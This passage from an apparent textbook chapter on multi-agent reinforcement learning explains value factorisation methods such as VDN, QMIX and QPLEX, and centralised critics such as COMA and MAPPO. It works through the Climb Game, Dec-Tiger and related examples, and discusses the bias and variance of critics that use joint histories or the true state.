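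2. The trainer samples an episode and gives each agent's network that agent's own history.
3. It adds up the local values of the actions the agents took.
4. It compares the sum with a target and changes all the networks to reduce the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(r + \gamma \sum_i \max_{b_i} Q_i^-(h_i',b_i) - \sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)\Big)^2\Big].$$

Here $Q_i^-$ is an older copy of the agent's network, which keeps the target steady. The target should contain the value of the best joint action. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the trainer can find this value by maximising each agent's local value separately, because the maximum of a sum of local values is the sum of their maxima. For ten agents with four actions each, the trainer compares 40 local values instead of about a million joint ones.

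Suppose two VDN agents value their actions at 3 and 4, and the episode ends with a reward of 10. The sum is 7, so the error is 3, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the values to 3.3 and 4.3. Independent Q-learners would each try to predict the whole 10, whereas VDN's agents learn values that add up to it, and nothing determines how they divide it. Adding 5 to every value of one agent and subtracting 5 from every value of the other would leave the sum and both agents' choices of action unchanged. Amato calls the local values utilities because none of them estimates a return on its own.

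After training, the trainer discards the sum, and each agent keeps its own network and picks the action with the highest local value.

Sunehag and colleagues wanted to avoid the problems of both independent learners and fully centralised learning, which can produce a "lazy agent". Once one agent has learned something useful, the other's exploration disrupts it and lowers the team's reward, so the second agent learns to do very little. In their two-player maze tasks, VDN did much better than either independent or fully centralised learning.

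A sum is exact if the reward splits into parts that each depend on one agent, as is nearly the case when two robots each push their own small box. Sunehag and colleagues also argue that VDN's centralised learning eases the coordination problem that Claus and Boutilier described. The Climb Game is a good test of that claim.

### Fitting the sum to the Climb Game

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out the local values that minimise VDN's error. If the $n$ agents observe the state and explore separately, the solution is

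$$Q_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\big[y(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big] - \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}}\big[y(s,\mathbf{a})\big] + w_i(s),$$

where $y$ is the target and the averages follow the training data. The $w_i$ are arbitrary constants that add up to zero across the agents.

The first term is the average result of agent $i$'s action over the actions its partners took, which is what an independent learner estimates. The other terms do not depend on agent $i$'s action, so they cannot change which action it prefers.

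In the Climb Game under uniform exploration, the average payoff is about −3.4. With $w_i$ set to zero, VDN therefore adds 1.7 to each independent learner's values. Agent 1's values for its three actions become −4.6, −5.9 and 5.4, and agent 2's become −4.6, −3.9 and 3.4. The table shows the sum of the two agents' values for each pair of actions, with the true payoff in brackets.

| | Agent 1 plays $u_1$ | Agent 1 plays $u_2$ | Agent 1 plays $u_3$ |
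|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Agent 2 plays $u_1$** | −9.2 (11) | −10.6 (−30) | 0.8 (0) |
| **Agent 2 plays $u_2$** | −8.6 (−30) | −9.9 (7) | 1.4 (6) |
| **Agent 2 plays $u_3$** | −1.2 (0) | −2.6 (0) | 8.8 (5) |

VDN ranks $(u_3,u_3)$ highest, estimating its payoff as 8.8 when the true value is 5. It estimates −9.2 for the best joint action, whose true payoff is 11. The training loss uses the joint actions and their payoffs, including this one, but the model has only six numbers, one for each local action of each agent, to describe nine payoffs. It cannot represent that $u_1$ is good with $u_1$ and terrible with $u_2$, so it averages the two.

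More data of the same kind would not help, but different data might. Because VDN's preferences match those of independent learners, both agents prefer $u_1$ once each plays it more than about 65 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues prove a related general result, that VDN has at least one stable solution that gives the best joint policy if agents collect data with their current policies and explore little enough. A team that already plays $(u_1,u_1)$ can therefore keep playing it, though uniform exploration would not lead the team to it. Wang and colleagues also construct a task with two states and two actions per agent in which VDN's values grow without limit when it is trained on uniform data.

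*UneVEn* (2020) reports that VDN began to fail in predator-prey tasks when the penalty was only between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of the reward.

### QMIX: a monotonic mixture

An agent needs its local values only to rank its own actions, and a plain sum is stricter than that requires. QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) describe in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the sum with a mixing network:

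$$Q_{tot} = f_s(Q_1,\dots,Q_n), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 .$$

The condition means that raising a local value never lowers the joint value. The joint value is therefore at its maximum when every agent picks the action with its highest local value.

QMIX enforces the condition by keeping the mixing network's weights non-negative. Separate networks, called hypernetworks, compute those weights from the true state. In the box task, the weights could depend on how far the large box is from the goal. The state does not enter the mixing network directly, because the non-negative weights would restrict how it affects the joint value. Training uses the same kind of squared error as VDN. Afterwards, the trainer discards the mixing network and the hypernetworks, and the agents keep their local value networks.

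Rashid and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a two-step game. Agent 1 first chooses which of two payoff tables the team will face. In the first table, every joint action gives 7. In the second, the team gets 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. After training on fully random play, VDN valued the best outcome in the second table at 6.51, so agent 1 chose the first table and the team earned 7. QMIX learned the correct value of 8, so agent 1 chose the second table. VDN's agents would have acted correctly in the second table, but agent 1 avoided it because the low estimate was part of the training target for the first step.

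QMIX still cannot represent a game, such as the Climb Game, in which an agent's best action depends on what another agent does at the same moment. If agent 2's local value is highest for $u_1$, the mixed value must be at least as high for $u_1$ as for $u_2$, whatever agent 1 plays. But when agent 1 plays $u_2$, the true payoff is −30 if agent 2 plays $u_1$ and 7 if it plays $u_2$.

With all nine joint actions weighted equally, any monotonic mixture that favours $(u_1,u_1)$ has a total squared error of at least 1,443. One that favours $(u_3,u_3)$ can reduce the error to 997, so the closest fit does not lead the agents to the best joint action. However, Rashid and colleagues give a two-action game that QMIX cannot represent exactly but in which it still finds the best joint action.

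Weighted QMIX gives less weight to errors on joint actions that seem unimportant. According to Amato, there is always some set of weights that lets the method find the best policy. Choosing the weights requires an estimate of the best joint action, which comes from a second joint value network without the monotonic restriction.

### Individual-Global-Max

VDN and QMIX both ensure that the agents' best local actions together form the best joint action. *QTRAN* (2019) named this condition Individual-Global-Max, or IGM:

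$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1,a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n,a_n)\Big).$$

IGM restricts only the position of the maximum. In the Climb Game, any local values that rank $u_1$ first for both agents satisfy IGM, however badly they fit the other eight payoffs.

QTRAN learns an unrestricted joint value alongside a sum of local values. After a correction that depends only on the joint history, the sum must equal the joint value at the agents' preferred joint action and be at least as high as the joint value elsewhere. Suppose both agents value $u_1$ at 5.5 and their other actions at 5. The sum is then 11 for $(u_1,u_1)$, which matches the true payoff, and at least 10 for every other joint action, where the true payoffs are at most 7. These values meet QTRAN's conditions without any correction, but they would be a very poor fit under VDN.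 QTRAN enforces its conditions through penalties in the loss, which Rashid and colleagues found hard to optimise in complex tasks.

QPLEX builds IGM into the network. It splits each agent's values into the value of its best action, $V_i$, and an advantage $A_i$, which is zero for the best action and negative for the others. In simplified form, the joint value is

$$Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i \big[V_i + \lambda_i(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,A_i\big], \qquad \lambda_i > 0 .$$

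The weights $\lambda_i$ can depend on the joint action. Suppose both agents prefer $u_1$, the two $V_i$ add up to 11 and every other action has an advantage of −1. If agent 1 alone switches to $u_2$, a weight of 41 gives the correct payoff of −30. If both switch to $u_2$, weights that add up to 4 give the correct 7. QPLEX can represent all nine payoffs this way while both agents still choose $u_1$.

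Wang and colleagues prove that factorisations able to represent everything IGM allows converge to the optimal joint value. The proof assumes that observations reveal the state, that the data cover every joint action, and that each round of training finds the best possible fit, which neural networks may not do. Under these conditions, such a factorisation can solve the Climb Game from the joint data that VDN could not use.

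### Centralised critics

In the second family, the joint value does not have to split into local parts, because the agents never use it to choose actions. Each agent has its own policy, the actor, and the critic only helps to train it. Amato's basic version repeats four steps.

1. Each agent picks an action from its own policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$.
2. The trainer records the joint history, the joint action and the shared reward.
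3. It calculates the critic's error from the next joint history and joint action, and corrects the critic:

$$\delta = r + \gamma\,\hat Q(\mathbf{h}',\mathbf{a}') - \hat Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}).$$

4. It updates each actor using the joint value and that agent's own action and history:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha\gamma^t\,\hat Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i).$$

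The trainer discards the critic at the end, and the agents keep their policies.

Amato stresses that the critic uses centralised information to estimate the value of the current decentralised policies, not what a central controller could achieve. A critic that takes the joint history and joint action also has a more stable learning problem than an independent learner. The joint history and joint action determine the probabilities of the next observations and reward regardless of any agent's policy, so only the value of later steps changes as the other agents learn.

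Many versions subtract a baseline from the joint value. A baseline that does not depend on the agent's own action leaves the average update unchanged but can make individual updates less noisy. A common choice is the value of the joint history, $V(\mathbf{h})$. The difference $A(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) - V(\mathbf{h})$ is called an advantage, but unlike QPLEX's advantage, it can be positive.

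**MADDPG**, from 2017, handles continuous actions, such as how hard a robot pushes. Each policy $\mu_i$ outputs one exact action, so there are no action probabilities to adjust. Training instead uses the slope of the critic:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(h_i)\,\nabla_{a_i}Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\big|_{a_i=\mu_i(h_i)}\Big].$$

If the critic predicts a higher return when a robot pushes slightly harder and its partner's action stays the same, the robot's policy shifts towards a harder push. MADDPG explores by adding random noise to the actions, and it learns from a replay buffer. The original version gives each agent a separate critic because it also covers competing agents with different rewards. A cooperative team can use a single critic.

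**COMA**, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, tries to isolate each agent's contribution. Its baseline averages over the actions that one agent could have taken while its partners' actions stay fixed:

$$A_i(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\,Q(\mathbf{h},a_i',\mathbf{a}_{-i}).$$

Suppose both agents in the Climb Game act at random and play $(u_1,u_1)$. With agent 1's action fixed at $u_1$, agent 2's three actions give rewards of 11, −30 and 0, which average −6.3. Agent 2's advantage for $u_1$ is therefore 17.3, and the update makes $u_1$ more likely. If agent 1 plays $u_2$ instead, agent 2's advantage for $u_1$ is −22.3, and if agent 1 plays $u_3$, it is −3.7. These three advantages average −2.9, so over many rounds $u_1$ becomes less likely. COMA assigns credit correctly for each joint action, but the update still averages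 over the partner's actions.

COMA's formula closely resembles Wang and colleagues' solution for VDN, which also compares an action's average result with a baseline. The one difference they point out is that if every joint action earned the same reward, VDN would give each of the $n$ agents an equal share of it, while COMA would give each agent zero. This does not matter for COMA's policy gradient, which depends on differences between actions, but VDN needs the shares because its agents' values have to add up to the reward.

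**MAPPO** extends a popular single-agent method, PPO, by giving it a centralised critic. It limits how far each update can move a policy. Let $\rho_i$ be the new probability of the agent's action divided by the old one. Each actor maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" keeps the ratio between the two limits and $A$ is the joint advantage. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good action that had a probability of 0.5 earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.6. All agents use the same critic, and they often share one policy network too. Independent PPO has the same update but calculates the advantage from the agent's own history.

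MAPPO's agents all update at once, so their changes can still conflict. **HAPPO**, which Kuba and colleagues introduced in 2022, updates them in sequence. It splits the joint advantage into one part per agent. The first agent's part is what its action gains on average, and each later agent's part is what its action adds given the earlier agents' actions. For $(u_1,u_1)$ under random play, agent 1's part is −2.9 and agent 2's is 17.3, which sum to the joint advantage of 14.4. After updating one agent's policy, the trainer reweights the existing data to reflect the change, then updates the next agent. In theory, the team's return never falls and the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. This guarantee requires every agent to observe the state. During execution, the agents still act simultaneously, without access to each other's actions.

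### Which methods use the true state

The methods differ in whether and where they use the state during training.

| Method | True state in training | Discarded afterwards | Each agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | no | the sum | local values |
| QMIX | yes, to set the mixing weights | mixing network and hypernetworks | local values |
| QTRAN | not in its equations | joint value and correction | local values |
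| QPLEX | yes, to set the weights | the networks that combine local values | local values |
| MADDPG | optional | critics | its policy |
| COMA | yes, in the original critic | critic | its policy |
| MAPPO | yes, in the original critic | critic | its policy |
| HAPPO | yes, and its theory has agents observe it too | critic | its policy |

Factorisation methods use the state to combine the agents' local values, but not to compute those values. Amato reports that this is theoretically sound, because the state adds to the agents' histories without replacing them. It can still limit a method such as QPLEX, whose weights, as usually implemented, take the state but not the joint history, and so cannot represent everything that IGM allows under partial observability. A critic that takes the state in place of histories has a more serious problem, because its values can be biased.

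### Why a centralised policy cannot simply be split up

If every agent observes the state, an ordinary single-agent method can train a central controller, and each agent can then be given its part of the controller's policy. Under partial observability this may not work, because the controller's choice for one agent may depend on what another agent observed.

Suppose agent 1 sees the result of a coin toss and agent 2 does not. Agent 2 can name heads or tails, which earns the team 10 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, or it can pass, which always earns 8. A central controller reads agent 1's observation, names the correct side and earns 10 every time. If agent 2 learned to imitate the controller, it would name each side half the time and earn 5 on average. The best decentralised policy is to pass, but the controller never passes, so agent 2 cannot learn this policy by imitating it.

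Factorisation has the same limit. The best joint action in this game depends on the coin, but agent 2's local values cannot depend on it, so no local values satisfy IGM for both results of the toss, even with QPLEX's flexible weights.

Centralised policies also vastly outnumber decentralised ones, so most of them have no decentralised equivalent. Amato counts the deterministic policies for four agents, each with four actions and five observations, and histories of length ten. The number of decentralised joint policies has about 24 million digits, while the number of centralised policies has about $2 \times 10^{28}$ digits.

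### Is CTDE centralised enough?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Centralized Training with Decentralized Execution Framework Centralized Enough for MARL?* that the usual methods make too little use of the training phase. In QMIX, for example, only the mixing network receives the state. The agents' own networks receive no more information during training than they will during execution, and each agent explores without regard to what the others are about to do. Zhou and colleagues believe this makes the search for good joint policies inefficient.

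Teacher-student methods already give the teacher extra information. Zhou and colleagues object that most of these teachers choose their actions without considering the other agents' policies. They also point out that a teacher may demonstrate behaviour that a student lacks the information to copy.

The CADP method lets agents exchange advice during training and then gradually removes it. Each agent's network turns its observation into a message. Every agent calculates weights for all the messages, including its own, and combines the weighted sum with its own history to estimate the value of its actions. Late in training, about three-quarters of the way through in the StarCraft tests, the trainer adds a penalty for giving weight to other agents' messages. Once each agent puts all its weight on its own message, it can act without the others' messages.

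Training still uses the ordinary loss during this second stage, so the agents can adapt as the advice disappears. In the coin game, agent 2 could learn to pass once it no longer received agent 1's message. Pure imitation would not teach it to do this.

In the hardest of three StarCraft battles, adding CADP to QMIX raised the average win rate over five runs from 24 to 93 per cent. VDN, QPLEX and MAPPO improved as well. Agents acting without advice won almost no battles before the penalty began, but afterwards they won nearly as often as agents that still received advice. CADP also outperformed QMIX in a football simulation where each agent observes as much as the state contains, so access to hidden information cannot explain the whole benefit. But CADP changes the agents' networks as well as their training, and the comparison with plain QMIX does not separate their effects.

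Trained CADP agents face the same restriction as other decentralised agents, so the advice can help them find better policies but cannot raise the limit on what decentralised policies achieve. In the coin game that limit is 8, however much the agents share in training. In the hardest battle, removing the advice reduced performance only slightly, even when Zhou and colleagues set the agents' field of view to zero. Those agents apparently needed little of each other's current information once they had learned a good joint plan. Tasks in which one agent holds vital private information would be a harder test.

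Three years later, this approach is still uncommon. Amato's 2026 textbook lists a few related ideas, such as training agents to reconstruct the missing joint information from what they can observe themselves, or to mimic a central controller. Another method, FOP, assumes that the best centralised policy can be split into a separate policy for each agent. Amato expects all of them to perform poorly when the centralised and decentralised solutions differ substantially.

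## Does a centralised critic make agents cooperate better?

In the Climb Game, a critic that takes both agents' actions as input can learn that $(u_1,u_1)$ earns 11, so agents trained with such a critic seem likely to cooperate better than agents that each have a local one. Lowe and colleagues, who introduced MADDPG in 2017, argued that extra information makes learning easier and helps agents to coordinate. In 2019, Das and colleagues suggested that a centralised critic reduces variance, and Shihui Li and colleagues suggested that it stabilises training. Lyu and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that papers like these added other improvements to a centralised critic but did not test their methods with decentralised critics.

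Lyu and colleagues made that comparison and extended it in a longer study in 2024. Their two main algorithms both train a separate policy for each agent and differ only in the critic. One gives each agent $i$ a decentralised critic $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$, and the other trains every agent with a centralised critic $Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$. Neither critic receives the true state, so the comparison measures only the effect of giving the critic joint histories and actions.

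### The same gradient on average

Once both critics are accurate, the decentralised value is an average of the centralised one:

$$Q_i^{\pi}(h_i,a_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i \,\right].$$

The average runs over the partners' histories and actions, weighted by how often they occur together with $h_i$ and $a_i$. To prove this, Lyu and colleagues write an equation for each critic that relates its value at one step to its value at the next. With a discount factor below 1, each equation has exactly one solution. The averaged centralised values satisfy the decentralised critic's equation, so they equal the decentralised values.

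The expected policy gradients are then equal too:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\left[\, Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \right]
&= \mathbb{E}\left[\, \mathbb{E}\left[ Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \mid h_i,a_i \right] \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \right] \\
&= \mathbb{E}\left[\, Q_i^{\pi}(h_i,a_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \right].
\end{aligned}$$

The first step works because $\nabla \log \pi_i$ depends only on agent $i$'s own history and action, so it stays fixed while the partners' histories and actions vary. Peshkin and colleagues used the same property for agents that learn directly from returns. A decentralised critic averages over the partners' histories and actions while it learns its values, whereas with a centralised critic this averaging happens later, over many policy updates.

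Suppose both agents start the Climb Game by acting at random. When agent 1 plays $u_1$, the centralised critic gives a value of 11, −30 or 0, depending on agent 2's action. Over many rounds, the average weight on $u_1$ in agent 1's updates is

$$\frac{11 - 30 + 0}{3} \approx -6.3.$$

The averages for $u_2$ and $u_3$ are −7.7 and 3.7. A decentralised critic gives the same three numbers, so agent 1 moves towards $u_3$ with either critic. The centralised critic contains the payoff of 11, but the update uses it only when agent 2 also plays $u_1$, so action shadowing is just as severe as with a decentralised critic.

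In 50 runs with each type of critic, the agents settled on $(u_3,u_3)$, for a payoff of 5. A fully centralised controller always found $(u_1,u_1)$. Claus and Boutilier's Q-learners eventually moved from $(u_3,u_3)$ to $(u_2,u_2)$, but policy-gradient agents are likely to take longer, because the expected update for an action shrinks as the action becomes less probable, and both agents rarely play $u_2$ by the time it becomes worthwhile.

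The averaging also has an advantage, because it stops the critic from reinforcing behaviour that only a central controller could achieve. In the game where only agent 1 sees a coin toss, agent 2 can either name the result or pass and receive a guaranteed reward of 8. The centralised critic assigns naming heads a value of 10 or 0, depending on the coin. These values average 5, which is less than 8, so agent 2 learns to pass.

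Lyu and colleagues conclude that, in theory, a centralised critic cannot be expected to produce a better policy than a decentralised one. This holds for agents that follow the exact gradient from the same starting point. When agents estimate gradients from samples, chance can lead the two algorithms to different local optima, as the 2024 study acknowledges. The theorem also covers only one way of using joint values. Claus and Boutilier's agents benefited from joint values when choosing which actions to explore, and Lyu and colleagues suggest looking for ways to steer the policies towards better joint actions.

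### More variation between updates

Although the two gradients agree on average, individual updates can differ. Lyu and colleagues prove that an accurate centralised critic makes the updates vary at least as much as an accurate decentralised one does. Apart from a constant factor, the difference in total variance is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, \operatorname{Var}\left( Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \mid h_i,a_i \right)\, \lVert \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \rVert^2 \right] \ge 0 .$$

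The variance inside the brackets measures how much the joint value changes with the partners' histories and actions while agent $i$'s own history and action stay fixed. It is zero if the partners don't affect the value.

The Morning Game is a small example. Agent 1 chooses the food for breakfast and agent 2 chooses the drink.

| | Agent 1 picks pickles | Agent 1 picks cereal |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Agent 2 picks vodka** | 1 | 0 |
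| **Agent 2 picks milk** | 0 | 3 |

If both agents choose at random, agent 1's decentralised critic always values cereal at 1.5, while the centralised critic values it at 3 when agent 2 picks milk and 0 when agent 2 picks vodka. For pickles, the decentralised value is always 0.5 and the centralised value is 1 or 0.

Suppose a single parameter sets how strongly agent 1 prefers cereal. At even odds, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 after cereal and −0.5 after pickles (for a standard logistic policy). The decentralised critic then produces updates of 0.75 and −0.25 equally often. The centralised critic produces 1.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Both sets average 0.25, so agent 1 learns to pick cereal either way, but the variance is 0.25 with the decentralised critic and 0.56 with the centralised one. Lyu and colleagues ran the game 200 times with each critic. For a given action, the gradient varied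 between rounds only with the centralised critic.

Partners' observations can add variance in the same way. In the Guess Game, each agent sees a random binary signal and tries to guess the other's. The team earns 10 if both guess correctly, loses 10 if neither does and otherwise gets nothing. A decentralised critic values every guess at 0. A centralised critic has access to both signals, so its values are 10 a quarter of the time, −10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so their variance is 50.

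For the experiments, Lyu and colleagues added a safe action that earns 5 if both agents choose it. Agents with decentralised critics reliably learned to choose it, while those with a centralised critic did so less consistently. Raising the stakes from 10 to 100 made the inconsistency worse, and averaging each update over more data reduced it. Both effects would be expected if noise was the cause.

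### Results on larger tasks

The 2021 paper also compared the two critics on a range of common test problems, using settings tuned by grid search and mostly 20 runs per method.

| Task | What the agents have to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | find out which door hides a tiger, then open the other one together | decentralised critics did better |
| Cleaner | split up to cover two paths through a maze | decentralised critics did better |
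| Move Box | carry a box to a distant target worth 100 instead of a near one worth 10 | both settled for 10 |
| Capture Target | reach a moving target's cell at the same time | the centralised critic fell behind as the grid grew |
| Cross, Antipodal and Find Treasure | navigate together, in most cases without colliding | decentralised critics were more reliable |
| Three easy StarCraft battles | defeat a computer-controlled enemy | similar |

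The two critics also performed similarly on several other tasks, including versions of predator-prey and box pushing. These results and the Move Box result agree with the theorem on equal gradients. The far target in Move Box is an example of action shadowing, because an agent that heads for it achieves nothing unless its partner goes there too.

In **Dec-Tiger**, each step of listening gives the team a reward of −2 and gives each agent a hint that is right 85 per cent of the time. The reward is 20 if both agents open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's door and −100 if they open different doors. Agents with a centralised critic eventually stopped listening and opened a prearranged door at the first step, which averages −15. Poorly coordinated listening averages even less. If each agent listens twice and then opens the door that seems safer, guessing if the hints conflict, the pair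 opens different doors about a quarter of the time and averages −16.175. Lyu and colleagues argue that noisy updates kept the policies changing, so the agents could not rely on each other enough to make listening worthwhile.

In **Cleaner**, the team earns a point for each new cell it visits, so the agents should take different paths. With a centralised critic, both took the longer path. Lyu and colleagues again attribute this to unstable policies, arguing that an agent that keeps wandering off its own path covers too little ground, so taking the longer path together becomes safer.

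In Capture Target, two agents chase a target across a grid that wraps around at the edges. Each knows its own position but fails to see the target clearly 30 per cent of the time. Lyu and colleagues increased the grid from 4×4 to 12×12 and attribute the centralised critic's relative decline entirely to the greater variety of partner observations. But a larger grid also makes captures rarer and gives the centralised critic many more joint histories to learn about, so the decline could also have occurred because the critic had not yet learned accurate values.

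The StarCraft result is limited too. Lyu and colleagues chose easy battles because the basic versions of both algorithms struggled with harder ones. We therefore can't conclude from the similar results that the critics would be equally useful in harder battles.

### When the critics are still learning

Both theorems assume that the critics have converged to the correct values for the current policies. In practice, the policies change while the critics are learning, and this affects decentralised critics more.

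In the Morning Game, suppose agent 2 increases its probability of picking milk from 50 to 90 per cent. The correct decentralised value of cereal rises from 1.5 to 2.7. With a learning rate of 0.1, the decentralised critic's estimate will have reached only about 2.3, on average, after ten more rounds with cereal. Until the estimate catches up, agent 1's updates are biased towards agent 2's old behaviour. The centralised values of cereal, 3 with milk and 0 without, don't change. In longer tasks, a centralised critic's estimates become outdated only in the value they assign to later steps.

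Lyu and colleagues therefore describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. A centralised critic usually has less bias while it is learning, but its policy updates vary more. Which matters more depends on the task and team size. Adding partners makes a decentralised critic's targets noisier, but it also enlarges a centralised critic's input and can add variance to its policy updates. In their 2021 experiments, stable policy updates seemed to matter more than stable values.

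The variance theorem has another limitation. It weights each policy update by an action value $Q$, but Lyu and colleagues note that practical actor-critic programs usually learn only a history value $V$ and weight the update by

$$r + \gamma \hat V(h') - \hat V(h).$$

The reward $r$ varies with the partners' actions under either critic. In the Morning Game under random play, both critics would learn a value of 1 for the history and weight the update by $r - 1$, so their updates would have the same variance.

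A centralised critic can also have lower variance. Suppose agent 2 sees a coin toss, and the team earns 10 for heads and loses 10 for tails, whatever the agents do. A centralised critic that receives agent 2's observation predicts the reward exactly, so agent 1's policy stays the same. If agent 1 uses its own critic instead, that critic predicts 0 and its policy moves in random directions. The theorem is correct for action values, but it does not show which critic gives noisier updates in common implementations.

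MAPPO's clipping is a further departure from the theory, because it can make the expected updates from centralised and decentralised critics differ. Once an action's probability has risen past the clipping limit, positive advantages have no effect, but negative ones still reduce the probability. If a centralised critic gives advantages of 3 and −1 equally often, only the −1 has an effect. A decentralised critic that gives their average, 1, has no effect.

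These differences may not matter much in practice. Amato reports that MAPPO and independent PPO typically perform similarly on standard benchmarks, although the independent version he describes shares its networks between agents. A version of MAPPO could outperform both when its designers gave the critic only relevant information. The difficulty of learning from a large input may therefore hide some of the benefit of joint information.

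### Why a critic needs more than the true state

COMA and MADDPG made it popular to train critics on the true state, which is often much more compact than a joint history. But if the state replaces the histories, the critic can be wrong even after unlimited training. The same state can follow many different histories, and the agents may act differently after each one. A state value averages over all of them:

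$$Q^{\pi}(s,\mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h} \mid s}\left[\, Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h},s,\mathbf{a}) \right].$$

Because that average mixes the histories together, averaging it over the possible states does not generally recover the value of any one history.

Lyu and colleagues demonstrate this with the Dec-Tiger agents that listen twice and then open a door. With no discounting, the door opening is worth −12.175 on average, so the value of listening at the start is

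$$-2 - 2 - 12.175 = -16.175.$$

The state is only the tiger's position, which never changes during an episode. A state-only critic therefore has no information about how many times the agents have already listened. They spend two of their three steps listening, so the critic's equation gives a two-thirds chance that another listening step will follow. This implies three listening steps on average instead of two:

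$$3 \times (-2) - 12.175 = -18.175.$$

The error is much larger later in the episode. Suppose both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, which makes it 99.9 per cent likely to be there. If they listened once more, they would still both open the right-hand door, whatever they heard. Listening is therefore worth about 17.9, which is the expected reward of 19.93 for opening the door minus the penalty of 2 for listening. (Lyu and colleagues give 19.93, which omits the penalty.) The state-only critic still gives −18.175 for both possible positions of the tiger, so no weighted average of the two values can correct the error.

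The underlying problem is that the critic has different information from the policies it trains. A state-only critic receives the tiger's location as input, so listening adds nothing to its information, but the agents have to listen to find out where the tiger is before they act. The critic therefore cannot distinguish agents that have gathered enough information from agents that have not.

These errors can carry over to the policy gradient. If a policy has a separate parameter for each history and action, each parameter's update is proportional to the critic's average value for that history and action. A wrong average gives a wrong update, and the usual guarantee of convergence to a local optimum no longer applies.

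Even an unbiased state-only critic can add noise. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a barista who does not know whether a customer wants tea or coffee, and earns 1 for the right drink and −1 for the wrong one. If both preferences are equally likely, serving tea has an expected value of 0, but a state-only critic assigns it 1 or −1, depending on which drink the customer wants.

State-only critics still perform well on some popular benchmarks. When Lyu and colleagues trained COMA with different critics, the state-based version did best in most of the StarCraft battles. Each unit in these battles sees everything within a certain range, and more distant units rarely affect what it should do. Remembering earlier observations adds little, so different histories that lead to the same state have similar values. Amato calls state-only critics unsound for Dec-POMDPs in general, but accepts that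 they can work when the task is almost fully observable or memory helps little.

In Move Box, the state-based critic also led agents to the distant target worth 100, which the history-based critics had missed. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the critic's bias or variance happened to push the agents out of a poor local optimum. In a recycling task, two robots must judge each other's battery level before they collect large items together. None of the critics tested, including the state-based one, led the robots to collect these items together.

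### Combining the state with histories

A critic can use the state without this bias if it also receives the joint history. Averaging its values over the states that are possible after a given history recovers the correct history value:

$$Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid \mathbf{h}}\left[\, Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h},s,\mathbf{a}) \right].$$

In the Dec-Tiger example, after both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, this critic assigns another listen a value of 18 if the tiger is on the left. If the tiger is on the right, the value is −52, because both agents will open the tiger's door. Weighted by the probabilities of the two states, these values average about 17.9, as they should. The critic's input includes the history, so it can distinguish a first listen from a third.

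A history-state critic therefore gives the same expected policy gradient as a centralised or decentralised history critic. But in theory, the gradient varies most with a history-state critic and least with a decentralised one, because each extra input adds differences that the policy has to average out.

Lyu and colleagues nevertheless recommend history-state critics as the default for an unfamiliar task. The state makes values easier to learn, and in their experiments this usually outweighed the extra variance. On most tasks, history-state critics performed about as well as simpler ones, and they usually did better on complicated or less observable tasks. In a predator-prey task, they clearly outperformed critics that used only the state or only histories, especially late in training. Where central training is difficult or impossible, Lyu and colleagues recommend decentralised critics.

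### Why the state does not bias value factorisation

QMIX also uses the true state during training, but in a way that avoids this bias. The theory behind value factorisation methods like QMIX usually assumes histories, while most implementations replace some of them with the state, so Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

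A centralised critic could reasonably have been expected to cause problems, because the best joint action when the state is known may be one that the agents cannot choose from their own histories, as in the coin game.

QMIX prevents this because its mixing network is monotonic in every state, so the state can change how large the highest joint value is, but not which joint action has it. Marchesini and colleagues prove that using the state adds no bias to QMIX or QPLEX compared with versions that do not use it.

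It is still unknown whether Weighted QMIX is biased. Its existing theory assumes that agents observe the state, and the proofs for QMIX and QPLEX do not apply to it.

Marchesini and colleagues also replaced the state with constant or random vectors, and the agents could perform as well as with the true state, or better. The success of a factorisation method that uses the state is therefore weak evidence that the information in the state helped.

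## Are baselines called independent really independent?

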